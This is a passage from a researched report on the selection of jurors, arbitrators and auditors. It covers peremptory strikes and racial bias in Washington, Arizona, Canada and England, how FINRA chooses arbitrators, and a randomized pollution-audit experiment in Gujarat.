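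Johnson accepted in *Bell* that the court had designed the rule to be overinclusive. Mungia defended the low bar by arguing that judges have already removed anyone who cannot be fair, so a refused strike only keeps a qualified juror. That argument is good if challenges for cause work well, but if judges miss some biased jurors, some refused strikes will leave one on the jury. Reversals are also burdensome. Bell will get a new trial because of one strike, although nobody has shown that the twelve people who convicted him were unfair.

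Critics also complain that the rule makes judges ignore valid reasons for a strike. A juror who says he wasn't paying attention gives both sides good reason to worry, whatever his race. The rule's defenders can answer that lawyers have often used inattention as an excuse for removing people of colour, and that they rarely strike every inattentive juror. Yu agreed with the result in *Bell* but doubted that appeal judges reading a transcript could detect unconscious bias better than the trial judge. Her doubt seems justified about demeanour, though a transcript records what each juror said more reliably than memory does.

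Lawyers may also learn to give reasons that are not on the list. One legal scholar cited by McMurdie and colleagues expects them to shift to these reasons, which the scholar considers endless. But the list only creates a presumption, and in both states the judge must test an unlisted reason against the general standard. This should stop crude substitutes, but an ordinary reason such as working nights will be hard to judge if no other juror is comparable.

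Longer lists of presumptively invalid reasons for a strike create new difficulties. California's list includes a juror's job if members of a protected group disproportionately hold that kind of job. The Daily Journal asked whether a judge who accepts a lawyer's claim about who works in a profession is also relying on a stereotype. Employment statistics could settle some of these disputes, but a lawyer is unlikely to have them ready during jury selection.

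Judges must sometimes guess a juror's race as well. The trial judge in *Bell* found it "very difficult to determine" juror 39's origins, and the defence lawyer said only that the juror was, or looked, Native American. Gordon McCloud answered this criticism in a separate opinion in the case, writing that the federal test already required such judgments and that courts had rarely faced the problem because the test was so ineffective.

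*Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection* (Sloan, 2020) reports that prosecutors objected from the start that the rule was slanted against them. The rule's text treats both sides alike, and judges have already used it against defence lawyers. *Fixing Forty Years of Failure* (Donoghue, 2026) illustrates why covering defence lawyers matters with the Georgia trial of the men who killed Ahmaud Arbery, a young Black man out jogging. Defence lawyers struck almost every eligible Black juror. The judge found "intentional discrimination" but thought the federal test obliged him to accept the lawyers' race-neutral reasons. Under an objective test, he would not have had to decide whether those reasons were sincere.

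Prosecutors who can no longer strike jurors for distrusting the police may instead try to remove them for cause. Neither state's test covers such removals. The California Legislature said it did not intend to expand challenges for cause or make them easier to win, but it provided no way to enforce this, so the main safeguard is the judge. In *Hogan*, a man said he should not be on the jury but also said he could be fair, so the judge refused to remove him for cause. A judge who granted such challenges more readily could remove jurors who distrust the police without any test for racial bias.

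Yu concluded in *Bell* that Washington should abolish peremptory strikes. Gordon McCloud wanted to give the rule more time because she thought abolition would hurt criminal defendants most. Arizona's supreme court had already declined to adopt a rule like Washington's in 2021 and abolished strikes instead.

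## Abolition in Arizona, Canada and England

Anyone may petition the Arizona Supreme Court to change a court rule. In January 2021 a working group asked the court to adopt a test much like Washington's. Three days later Peter Swann and Paul McMurdie, two judges on the state's court of appeals, asked it to abolish peremptory strikes instead.

Harawa (2025) describes their case in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*. They doubted that a stricter test would end racial strikes, and complained that Batson disputes had taken up countless hours but rarely led to a reversal. They also cited court data showing that, compared with their share of the population, Black jurors were underrepresented on criminal juries by 16 percent, Hispanic jurors by 21 percent and Native American jurors by 51 percent.

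Lawyers on both sides almost unanimously opposed abolition. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, the state's largest prosecutor, and the local National Lawyers Guild, which spoke for defendants, both made the familiar argument that strikes remove biased jurors whom judges would keep. Arizona Attorneys for Criminal Justice, a group of mostly defence lawyers, preferred the working group's test but thought abolition better than doing nothing. It also suggested taking strikes away only from prosecutors.

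KAWC (2021), an Arizona radio station, reported that nine of the ten superior court judges in Yavapai County wrote in support of abolition, while most in Mohave County opposed it.

On 30 August 2021 the Arizona Supreme Court abolished peremptory challenges in all civil and criminal trials from January 2022. It gave no reasons for the decision.

### What replaced strikes

A party who wants to remove a juror must now show that the juror probably cannot reach a fair and impartial verdict. The judge has to consider everything the juror said and did during questioning. The judge may also excuse a juror without finding bias if both sides agree.

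Because lawyers now depend on challenges for cause, the court also changed how jurors are questioned. If a party asks, the judge must allow enough time for the lawyers' own questions. The official commentary advises against rigid time limits and encourages judges to send jurors a written questionnaire about the case. Under the commentary, judges should no longer coax jurors into promising to set their opinions aside. Arizona courts had previously seated people who gave ambiguous answers to such coaxing.

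An Arizona judge should let the burgled woman from the first section explain her doubts and should not press her until she says "I can be fair". If she says it anyway, the judge should still consider her hesitation. But if the judge believes her, she stays on the jury, and the defence lawyer no longer has a peremptory challenge to remove her.

By April 2022, 85 percent of Maricopa County's superior court judges said they were using case-specific questionnaires, according to McMurdie and colleagues. The survey also found that 91 percent said they had reduced or stopped coaxing jurors. The judges were reporting their own compliance with the new rules, so they may have overstated it a little.

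### Maricopa County before and after

McMurdie and colleagues compared jury selection in 2019 and 2022 in Maricopa County, home to more than 60 percent of Arizonans. McMurdie was assessing a change he had proposed. Most of the figures came from the Arizona Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.

The main measure is the loss rate, which is a group's share of the panels minus its share of the juries. In 2019 people who were not white made up 23.4 percent of criminal panels and 20.0 percent of criminal juries, a loss of 3.4 percentage points. In 2022 the loss was about a third smaller in criminal trials and about a sixth smaller in civil trials. For Hispanic jurors alone, the loss fell sharply in criminal trials but rose in civil ones.

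A third of 3.4 points is about 1.1 points, or one more non-white juror in every seven or eight juries of twelve. That gain is modest, but strikes had caused only part of the loss, and they had little effect on who reached the courthouse. Hispanic people were 32 percent of the county's population in 2020 but less than 20 percent of its jurors in 2019.

Opponents had predicted that biased jurors would cause more hung juries and mistrials, and that jury selection would take longer. The table gives the results. The last three rows compare 2022 with 2018 and 2019 combined, and the 2022 conviction figure includes verdicts up to April 2023.

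| Maricopa County | With strikes | Without strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hung juries in criminal trials | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Mistrials in criminal trials | 23 of 451 | 3 of 195 |
| Criminal charges ending in conviction | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average length of a criminal trial | 7.0 days | 7.2 days |
| Panel members needed per juror (median) | 3.8 | 2.6 |

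The clearest change, in the last row, is that a jury of twelve now needs a panel of about 31 people, down from about 46. Jury selection took longer in the first months of 2022, but by the end of the year it took about as long as before.

Juries hung in just under 7 percent of criminal trials in both years, but there were so few trials that the true rate could have risen by four percentage points without showing up in these figures. Hung juries are also a poor measure of bias, because a biased juror may vote with the majority, and twelve people who share a bias will find it easy to agree.

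The conviction rate fell by nearly three percentage points, although defence lawyers had feared a rise. The comparison covers about 1,800 charges, many from the same trials, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

Other things changed between 2019 and 2022. McMurdie and colleagues mention the pandemic, the new questionnaires, and a law that let more jurors claim lost wages from September 2022. The number of criminal jury trials also fell by more than half, so the cases that reached a jury may have been different. The panels appear to have changed too, because the share of civil jurors who were people of colour rose by 15 percent, or nearly three percentage points, and the smaller loss of people of colour between panel and jury accounts for less than half a point of that.

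### Whether prosecutors used challenges for cause instead

Harawa doubts that abolition will do much for racial justice, because prosecutors who want to remove Black jurors can use challenges for cause. He cites Thomas Frampton's research on 317 Louisiana trials, in which prosecutors' challenges for cause removed Black jurors at 3.24 times the rate of white jurors. In 83 Mississippi trials, prosecutors were 6.8 times as likely to challenge a Black juror for cause as a white one. Lawyers in both states still had peremptory strikes at the time, so these figures don't show what prosecutors would do without them. But they do show that challenges for cause can produce a large racial gap on their own. Some of the gap may come from grounds that judges accept as evidence of bias, such as distrust of the police or knowing someone in the case.

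The Maricopa figures are a partial answer to Harawa. The loss rate counts everyone removed between the panel and the jury for any reason, so even if prosecutors turned to challenges for cause in criminal trials, these did not make up for all the strikes they had lost. McMurdie and colleagues offer no similarly reassuring explanation for the rise in the Hispanic loss rate in civil trials.

### The comparison with New Mexico

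An overall conviction rate can stay the same while one group does better and another does worse. Halper and Kashner therefore compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else. They collected online criminal records from Maricopa County and from New Mexico, a neighbouring state with a large Hispanic population, where lawyers can still use peremptory strikes.

They compared the conviction rates of Hispanic and other defendants who faced a jury on the same charge in the same year. They measured how much the gap changed in Maricopa County after January 2022, then subtracted the change in New Mexico over the same period. The subtraction should remove the effect of anything else that affected Hispanic defendants throughout the region, such as a shift in public opinion.

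Before abolition, Hispanic defendants in Maricopa County were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be convicted, and afterwards about 6 points less likely. The gap in New Mexico hardly changed. Halper and Kashner estimated that abolition lowered the conviction rate of Hispanic defendants relative to others by 13.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 23 points. Other versions of the calculation gave falls of 14 to 17 points.

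The gap's reversal is odd, because abolishing strikes should have brought the gap close to zero if strikes had caused all of it. Hispanic defendants who went to trial may have faced weaker evidence than others, in which case equal conviction rates would not have been fair to them. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the true fall could be 8 points or less.

The effect is also large compared with the change in who sat on juries. The Hispanic share of criminal jurors rose by 15 percent between 2019 and 2022, adding at most about a third of a person to a jury of twelve. Halper and Kashner had no information about jurors, but they suggest that strikes may have removed people who differed in ways other than ethnicity. For example, a prosecutor might have struck people who seemed sceptical of the police, whatever their background.

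Arizona changed other rules on the day it ended strikes, and those changes could also explain the result. Jurors now answer more questions, and judges are supposed to stop coaxing them into promising to be fair. Either change could have removed some jurors biased against Hispanic defendants. The comparison with New Mexico cannot separate these effects, so the 13 points are better attributed to all the new rules together than to ending strikes alone.

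### How well the result holds up

Court records in Maricopa County do not give a defendant's ethnicity, so Halper and Kashner inferred it from surnames. They counted a defendant as Hispanic if most people with that surname are Hispanic in census data. For about 93 percent of defendants, the surname is a strong clue to whether they are Hispanic. The method misclassifies some people, but such mistakes would normally make a gap look smaller rather than create one.

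A more serious worry is that different cases went to trial after the change. If Hispanic defendants expected kinder juries, more of those with weak defences might have refused plea bargains, raising their conviction rate and hiding part of the effect. Halper and Kashner found no significant change in how often Hispanic defendants went to trial or pleaded guilty.

Halper and Kashner also looked at bench trials, which a judge decides without a jury. These trials involve no strikes, so abolition should have made no difference. They found no significant change and say they expected this. But their estimate is a rise of 7.7 points, with a margin of error of about 44 points either way. A fall of 13 points would not have been statistically significant either, so this check adds almost no evidence.

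Halper and Kashner also compared judges. Before 2022, if Hispanic defendants fared unusually badly before a judge in one four-year period, they tended to do so in the next. After abolition that pattern disappeared. Halper and Kashner infer that strikes had done the most harm in those courtrooms, perhaps because the prosecutors there used them more aggressively. The pandemic could also have weakened the pattern, since a judge who held few jury trials in 2020 and 2021 would have a less reliable record to predict from.

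There is less evidence from Arizona than the size of the dataset suggests. The main calculation uses 23,773 observations, but a version limited to Maricopa County uses only 1,549, so most of the main sample seems to come from New Mexico. Still, the Maricopa version, which controls for the defendant's age and criminal record, the judge and the public defender, produces almost the same result.

The study is a working paper from November 2024 and apparently has not been published in a journal. Its result is good evidence that Hispanic defendants did better after the change, but not yet a reliable measure of how much better. Arizona State University's *RAPID* project, which had nearly $200,000 from the National Science Foundation, was designed to study how the ban affected questioning, jury diversity and verdicts. It ended in November 2024, apparently without any published findings on these questions.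 Data on the jurors would help most, because they could show whether the juries that treated Hispanic defendants differently also had a different makeup.

If the effect is real, it could also influence plea bargains. Only 1.25 percent of criminal charges in Maricopa County reach a jury, while about 70 percent end in a guilty plea. A defendant with better odds at trial can hold out for a better plea deal. Halper and Kashner did not examine the terms of those deals.

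### Why judges and trial lawyers disagree

Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 people who work in Arizona's courts for *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*. Judges supported abolition largely because they thought it made jury selection more efficient. Trial lawyers regretted losing control over who sat on the jury, and thought trials had become less fair as a result. The two groups also disagreed about how the ban had affected disputes over challenges for cause.

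Judges and lawyers each have an interest in their answer. Judges no longer have to decide whether a lawyer they see every week is lying about the reason for a strike, and they now have the final say on nearly every removal. Lawyers have lost peremptory challenges, which many of them believe they use well, although the evidence from Chicago suggests that they often don't.

Public defenders may be less hostile to abolition than trial lawyers in general. Hailey Badger Gordon interviewed some public defenders for *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, a law review note, and concluded that abolition was workable. She emphasized the other changes to juror questioning, which were meant to partly replace strikes.

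Harawa's main argument for keeping the defence's strikes is that an accused person has almost no control over what happens to him between arrest and sentence, and a strike lets him remove a juror he fears. This argument does not depend on how strikes affect verdicts. Harawa quotes an earlier warning by the law professor Charles Ogletree that, without strikes, defendants would face jurors "whom they hate or fear" and be powerless to remove them. Better questioning of jurors would not give the accused this power, because the judge would still decide whom to remove.

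But this argument supports only defendants' strikes, since prosecutors have no comparable need for a sense of control. Harawa therefore discusses ending strikes for prosecutors alone. That would protect the accused, but not jurors from defence lawyers who strike by race. In Maricopa County in 2019, defence lawyers struck white people disproportionately and struck Black people at a rate 57 percent below their share of the panels.

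### Attempts to bring strikes back

Within weeks of the change, Arizona legislators were debating a bill to restore strikes in at least some cases. Its supporters saw strikes as a last resort when a judge wrongly refuses a challenge for cause, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022). A House committee approved the bill, but the full House voted it down, although one supporter used a procedural move that allowed a second vote.

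By then, prosecutors generally wanted strikes back, while many defence lawyers preferred to leave the new rule alone, according to KJZZ's *Why defense attorneys are split on Arizona's new jury selection rule*. This is slight evidence that prosecutors had gained more from strikes, or at least that many defence lawyers thought so.

No other state had followed Arizona by late 2025. In New York, bills to end strikes in criminal trials stalled in committee twice. A similar bill failed in California, where civil rights groups and public defenders opposed it. An Oregon task force recommended abolition, but the council that writes the state's court rules proposed stronger safeguards instead.

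### Canada after the Stanley trial

Canada abolished peremptory challenges in 2019, largely because of one trial. In August 2016 Gerald Stanley, a white farmer in Saskatchewan, shot and killed Colten Boushie, a 22-year-old Cree man who had driven onto his farm with friends. Stanley said his gun had gone off by accident. During jury selection his lawyers struck five people who appeared to be Indigenous, without having to give a reason. A jury with no visibly Indigenous members acquitted him in February 2018.

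Nobody can know whether a different jury would have convicted him. But the case is awkward for anyone who wants to reserve strikes for defendants, because the defence used the strikes here, and the victim's family and community felt wronged.

The federal government introduced a bill to abolish strikes the next month. Its official explanation, which McMurdie and colleagues quote, was that lawyers might use strikes to discriminate and that abolition would strengthen public confidence in jury selection. The new law took effect in September 2019. It also had judges decide challenges for cause, which pairs of laypeople had previously decided.

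Pardeep Singh Chouhan was due to choose a jury for his murder trial on the day strikes ended. He argued that the change violated his constitutional right to an impartial jury. In *R v Chouhan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the abolition by eight votes to one, and a majority applied it to people already awaiting trial. According to the lead opinion, an accused person has a right to a fair jury but not to any particular way of choosing one. The U.S. Supreme Court had said much the same about strikes in *Ross*.

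Canadian defendants did not get the fuller questioning that Arizona introduced. Their lawyers can usually ask jurors only a few questions approved by the judge, often about racial prejudice or publicity. A defendant who distrusts a juror for some other reason will therefore find it hard to prove bias.

Canada relies partly on the judge's power to stand jurors aside, which means telling them to wait while the court tries to fill the jury with others. Judges could already do this for hardship or another reasonable cause. The 2019 law added a broader ground, maintaining public confidence in the administration of justice.

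The justices in *Chouhan* disagreed about how far this power goes. Michael Moldaver and Russell Brown, who wrote the lead opinion, thought that judges should not use it to shape a jury's racial makeup. Rosalie Abella thought they could use it to promote diversity. Judges have no client to favour, unlike the lawyers who used to strike jurors, but on her reading they would still be changing a random draw according to their own view of what a jury should look like.

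### England leaves a filter to the Crown

Before 1992, a Canadian prosecutor could stand aside up to 48 jurors in addition to using four strikes, while most defendants facing serious charges had twelve strikes. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Bain* (1992) that this imbalance was unconstitutional. England has kept a similar imbalance, though prosecutors there now use their power far less.

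Parliament ended the defence's peremptory challenges in England and Wales with the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Each defendant had been entitled to seven until 1977 and to three after that. Defendants tried together could pool their challenges, so six defendants could remove eighteen jurors. Complaints about pooling grew after 1985, when a jury acquitted a group of servicemen accused of spying in Cyprus. Their lawyers had pooled their challenges.

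The Act did not change the Crown's right to stand jurors by, essentially the practice Blackstone described. A juror who is stood by goes to the back of the line, and the prosecutor has to give a reason only if the court runs out of other potential jurors.

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, issued guidelines to limit this power when the defence lost its strikes. Prosecutors may use it when a juror is plainly unsuitable and the defence agrees, for example when someone who cannot read is about to serve in a trial with many documents. They may also use it when an authorised background check reveals a reason to exclude the juror and the Attorney General personally approves.

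In jury vetting, the police may check whether potential jurors have criminal convictions that disqualify them from serving, which is uncontroversial. In terrorism cases, and in national security cases where the court will hear some evidence in private, the Attorney General may also authorise a search of police intelligence and Security Service records. The government justifies these searches by saying that a juror might reveal secret evidence or hold political beliefs too extreme for a fair trial.

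The public learned about jury vetting in 1978, during the official-secrets trial of two journalists and a former soldier. Two years later Lord Denning, one of England's most senior judges, called vetting unconstitutional. His remark did not bind other courts, however, and the Court of Appeal soon accepted checks for criminal records.

The defence has no equivalent. It can challenge a juror for cause, but English lawyers can rarely question jurors, so they rarely have grounds. Under the guidelines, the prosecution should give the defence some indication if vetting suggests that a juror may be biased against the accused. But the prosecution may withhold the details, and the defence cannot check what it left out.

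Peremptory challenges can distort a random draw more when only one side has them. In the earlier example of a group that makes up 20 percent of the population, six strikes against the group left 81 percent of juries with no members of it when the other side also had six strikes. If the other side had none and the court called only 18 people, 95 percent of juries would have no members of the group, because the smaller panel would contain fewer of them to remove.

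English prosecutors do nothing like this under the guidelines, and few trials involve vetting. But because the guidelines are not an Act of Parliament, a future Attorney General could loosen them without a vote. They also allow vetting in the sort of trial where the government is most likely to care about the verdict, such as the prosecution of someone who has leaked its secrets. In such a case, a member of the government decides whether to search the jurors' records and whether to stand a juror by based on the results.

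## Choosing securities arbitrators and pollution auditors

Most jurors serve only once, so lawyers have no past verdicts to study and jurors gain nothing by pleasing a lawyer who might choose them again. Arbitrators, private judges whose decisions bind both sides, may hear many cases, and in securities disputes they earn a fee only when they are on a case. Environmental auditors often depend on the factories they inspect to hire them again. The power to choose arbitrators or auditors can therefore influence their decisions as well as determine who is selected.

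### How a customer and a broker pick arbitrators

Almost all American brokerage firms make their customers agree to arbitrate disputes instead of suing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, runs the arbitrations and has about 8,100 arbitrators on its roster. Arbitrators are "public" unless they have disqualifying ties to the financial industry, which make them "non-public." Public arbitrators with enough training and experience can also qualify as chairpersons.

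Suppose a customer claims $240,000 from a firm because its broker traded excessively in her account to earn commissions. Claims above $100,000 normally go to three arbitrators. A computer draws three lists at random from the arbitrators for that hearing location, and the parties may then strike names from each list. FINRA (2026) gave the current numbers in an August filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve changes to FINRA's rules.

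| List | Names drawn | Strikes for each party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public arbitrators qualified as chairpersons | 10 | 4 |
| Public arbitrators | 15 | 6 |
| Non-public arbitrators | 10 | 10 |

Each party ranks the names it has not struck, and FINRA adds the rankings. An arbitrator whom the firm ranks first and the customer fifth has a total of six, so FINRA prefers one whom the firm ranks third and the customer second, for a total of five. A customer who wants nobody from the industry can strike the whole non-public list. Under FINRA's *12402. Cases with One Arbitrator*, the computer draws ten names from the chairperson roster if the claim is small enough for a single arbitrator.

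Every party with its own lawyer gets a full set of strikes, so the customer may have fewer strikes than the other side. If the broker and the firm have separate lawyers, together they can strike twelve of the fifteen public arbitrators, while the customer can strike six.

FINRA (2025) announced an amendment, effective 26 January 2026, to "better balance" how the computer generates the public list. According to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Reforms Arbitrator Picks for Faster Finance Fights*, the proposal gave two chances of appearing on that list to public arbitrators who cannot chair a case, and one chance to those who can. The extra chance probably makes up for being excluded from the chairperson list.

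### Firms know the arbitrators better

Past awards are public, and FINRA sends both sides a report on every arbitrator on the list that includes his earlier cases. A customer could in theory work out who tends to be generous, but she will probably go through arbitration only once in her life. A large brokerage firm is a repeat party, which means it comes before the same pool of arbitrators many times and can learn their records. Some firms reportedly keep internal "strike lists", which resemble a jury consultant's ratings but can draw on the arbitrators' actual decisions.

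In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) measured this advantage using 4,699 customer disputes from 1998 to 2019. The average award was 53 percent of the amount requested, and the median request was $240,000. For 536 cases, they also had the random lists of arbitrators the parties chose from.

The researchers first estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others working in the same place and period, allowing for the allegations, the financial product and the adviser's record. Case characteristics explained 19 percent of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55 percent. That increase exaggerates the arbitrators' importance, because many had decided only a few cases and almost any set of labels would fit such data fairly well. When the researchers randomly shuffled the arbitrators among the cases, adding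 their identities still raised the figure to 37 percent. After a correction for noise, an arbitrator one standard deviation less generous than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

In the cases with known lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides were equally good at striking, the firm would remove the most generous arbitrators and the customer the least generous, and neither tendency would help an arbitrator get picked.

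Egan and colleagues found that adding much more detail about each case hardly changed their estimates of which arbitrators were generous. This makes it less likely that some arbitrators only look strict because the parties agree on them for weak claims, given their expertise. They also found that the effect of the firms' advantage fell by more than half after a 2007 rule change cut each party's strikes from an unlimited number to four on each list, as it should if the advantage came from striking.

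Customers can gain some of this knowledge by hiring a specialist lawyer. Those who hired lawyers from a bar association that specialises in investors' claims got arbitrators about 8 points more generous than customers without a lawyer did. These customers may differ from the others in other ways, but the result fits the idea that knowing the arbitrators helps.

### How the wish to be chosen changes decisions

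These comparisons show which arbitrators are stricter than others, but they cannot show whether the whole roster leans towards the industry. Egan and colleagues built a model to estimate that.

In the model, each side has four strikes from a list of ten arbitrators, numbered from 1 (the least generous) to 10 (the most generous). The firm knows their leanings and strikes 7 to 10. The customer knows nothing about them and strikes four at random, so each of the first six has the same chance of being chosen. Their average position is 3.5, compared with 5.5 for a random draw from all ten. If the customer knew as much as the firm, only numbers 5 and 6 would remain. The average would again be 5.5, but the outcome would vary much less than in a random draw.

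The firm gains this much even if no arbitrator changes his behaviour. But number 7 will never be picked while he is more generous than number 6. If he starts awarding slightly less, he can take number 6's place, and number 6 then has the same reason to award less. Arbitrators who cared only about their fees would all end up awarding as little as possible.

What limits this in the model is that arbitrators dislike departing from what they think is fair. Each one chooses how to lean so as to maximise

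chance of being chosen × (fee − θ × distance from the award he thinks fair),

where θ measures how much he minds. Egan and colleagues set the fee at $1,200, the basic pay for a typical four-day case. They then chose θ so that the model reproduced a rise of about 5 points in awards after the 2007 rule change. Their value implies that an arbitrator would lower an award by 1 percent of the amount claimed in return for an extra $100 of income.

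Firms don't have to bribe or even speak to an arbitrator for this to happen. Even a customer with an excellent lawyer can't avoid it, because she chooses from arbitrators who have adapted to customers who strike names without knowing much about them.

Wanting to be chosen again does not always make arbitrators biased. Earlier research on disputes between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators well, found that arbitrators make similar decisions. Each side removes anyone who leans towards the other, so an arbitrator who wants more work has reason to stay near the middle.

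### If the parties had no say

The model predicts that assigning arbitrators at random would raise the average award from 53 to 61 percent of the amount requested, or by roughly $60,000 on an average claim of about $760,000. Egan and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the difference to the firms' skill at striking candidates and 40 percent to arbitrators favoring the industry to be chosen.

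That split seems to depend on which effect the calculation removes first. In another version, firms kept their strikes but arbitrators stopped caring about future work, and awards rose by only about 1 point. This is probably because arbitrators who followed their own views would differ more from one another, so firms would gain more by striking the generous ones.

The model also gives estimates for smaller reforms.

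| Change | Effect on the average award, as a share of the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Six strikes instead of four, from a list of ten | −6 points |
| A list of fifteen instead of ten, with four strikes | +3.7 points |
| Both changes together | −0.7 points |
| Doubling arbitrators' fees | −6 points |
| Cutting arbitrators' fees by a quarter | +1 point |

FINRA made the first two changes together for the public list in 2017. People had proposed extra strikes and higher fees to help customers, and in the model both would help if customers knew the arbitrators as well as firms do. Since they don't, extra strikes mostly help firms, and higher fees give arbitrators more reason to please firms. Kostyshak and Sukhatme's proposal to give both sides more strikes in criminal trials carries the same risk if one side is much better at judging jurors.

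Random assignment would raise high awards more than low ones. The 10th percentile award would rise from 32 to 33 percent of the claim, and the 90th percentile award from 73 to 89 percent. Results would also depend more on luck, because nobody could strike the arbitrators with the most extreme views.

The 61 percent is an estimate of what arbitrators would award if they followed their own beliefs, which may not be what customers deserve. The model also assumes that customers know nothing about arbitrators. Those with specialist lawyers clearly know something, so the model may overstate the gain. Its estimate of how much arbitrators care about fees comes from their response to one rule change. The evidence that firms benefit from the present system is good, but the $60,000 figure is much less certain.

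FINRA proposed in August 2026 to give parties more choice of arbitrators. Under its current rules, if the parties strike everyone on a list, FINRA can appoint an arbitrator at random, whom they can challenge only for cause. Under the proposal, FINRA would instead give them a new list to strike and rank, because random appointments have proved unpopular. The change would affect few cases, since only 342 of 30,395 appointments in cases filed and closed from 2020 to 2025 were random appointments of this kind. But if Egan and colleagues are right, uninformed customers fare best under the random appointments that FINRA wants to replace.

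FINRA already assigns arbitrators at random when a request to remove a customer's complaint from a broker's record is filed separately from the customer's own claim. A computer picks three experienced public arbitrators, and the party making the request cannot strike any of them. The customer often has little reason to take part in such a case, so strikes could let the broker shape the panel almost unopposed.

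### The Leggett dispute

Parties strike arbitrators openly, after both sides have seen the list. But the investor Brian Leggett's case against Wells Fargo raised the possibility that a lawyer had arranged for FINRA to leave certain arbitrators off the lists for that lawyer's cases.

Leggett and his company had lost about $1.18 million in their Wells Fargo accounts. In June 2017 FINRA sent the parties a list of potential arbitrators that included Fred Pinckney. Terry Weiss, Wells Fargo's outside lawyer, asked FINRA to remove him for bias. Pinckney had been one of three arbitrators in an earlier case, *Postell*, which Weiss had lost for another brokerage firm. Weiss had accused those arbitrators of misconduct, and a federal judge had rejected the accusation.

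When Leggett's lawyer objected, Weiss replied that he had been told "verbally" that none of the *Postell* arbitrators would serve on any of his cases. Leggett's lawyer asked FINRA whether it had kept the other two off this list as well. FINRA did not answer, but it removed Pinckney and sent a new list.

The parties' rankings then put Kenneth Canfield, a lawyer who often sued banks, on the case. Wells Fargo had not used a strike on him, but it later persuaded FINRA to remove him for cause because colleagues at his law firm were suing Wells Fargo. In 2019 the arbitrators who heard the case rejected all the claims and ordered Leggett to pay $51,000 towards the other side's costs.

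Judge Belinda Edwards threw out that decision in the Superior Court of Fulton County's *Order Granting Motion to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2022). She found that Wells Fargo and Weiss had "manipulated" the selection process. She concluded that a "secret agreement" came to light only because FINRA accidentally put Pinckney on the list. She also found that the arbitrators had wrongly refused to hear relevant testimony, and that Wells Fargo had used perjured testimony and withheld a key document.

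FINRA's audit committee hired the law firm Lowenstein Sandler to investigate. The firm wrote in its June 2022 report, quoted in *Georgia Court of Appeals Reverses Leggett v. Wells Fargo* (2022), that it "does not believe that there was any agreement" between Weiss and FINRA about his cases. Because FINRA chose and paid the firm, this conclusion carries less weight than an independent investigator's would.

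On 2 August 2022, three appeal judges unanimously reversed Edwards's ruling, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo wins appeal of controversial court decision* (2022). They wrote that "nothing indicates that Wells Fargo manipulated the arbitrator pool", as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Wins Appeal in FINRA Arb Case* (2022). They also rejected her other reasons for throwing out the award.

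Edwards thought Pinckney's name had reached the list despite a standing arrangement, while the appeal judges thought its presence there showed that no such arrangement had operated in this case. They added that even if an agreement existed, the investors had not shown that it affected their arbitration. FINRA later summarised the ruling as finding no evidence of an agreement between FINRA and Wells Fargo, which goes further than the judges did on the alleged agreement with Weiss.

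Weiss claimed in writing that he had an assurance covering all his cases, and FINRA removed Pinckney at his request before the parties made their choices. But nobody has established that FINRA gave that assurance, that it kept the other two arbitrators off Leggett's list, or that different arbitrators would have decided for Leggett.

The Lowenstein review also drew attention to how FINRA's staff check each list by hand for conflicts of interest, which FINRA's arbitration codes did not mention at the time. SEC (2023) published a proposal to add this check to the codes, and they now include it. Some manual check is necessary because the computer cannot detect every conflict. But it lets staff change a random list before either side sees it, so the parties have to trust them to remove names only for good reasons.

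### Auditors chosen by the factories they inspect

A brokerage customer can strike arbitrators, but people living near a polluting factory in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had no say over who audited it. The state required many plants to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own private auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the usual system and changed four things for the others:

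- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent teams measured pollution again at a random sample of the plants, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would let their clients pass.

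Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement can't be explained simply by more honest people signing up for the new system.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the usual system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was now receiving honest reports and reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters.

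### Why random assignment can't take all the credit

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every plant in the new system also got the central payment and the checks. An auditor whom the plant had not chosen no longer needed to please it to get next year's work. He also knew that someone might measure the same chimney again, and he could afford to do the job properly. Any of these changes might have made him more honest on its own.

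Comparing the two years doesn't solve the problem, because it could at best suggest what the accuracy bonus added. Even that would be uncertain, since auditors might have improved because they had learned in the first year that the checks were real.

Random assignment alone might have had a much smaller effect. It removes auditors' reason to protect a future client, but it gives them no reason to measure carefully, and a plant manager could still offer a bribe on the day of the visit. Checks alone might also have fallen short if auditors thought keeping a steady client was worth the risk of being caught.

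To separate these effects, an experiment would need more groups of plants, for example one with random assignment only, one with checks only, one with both and one with neither. Splitting the 473 plants four ways would have left about 118 in each group, making all but the largest differences harder to detect.

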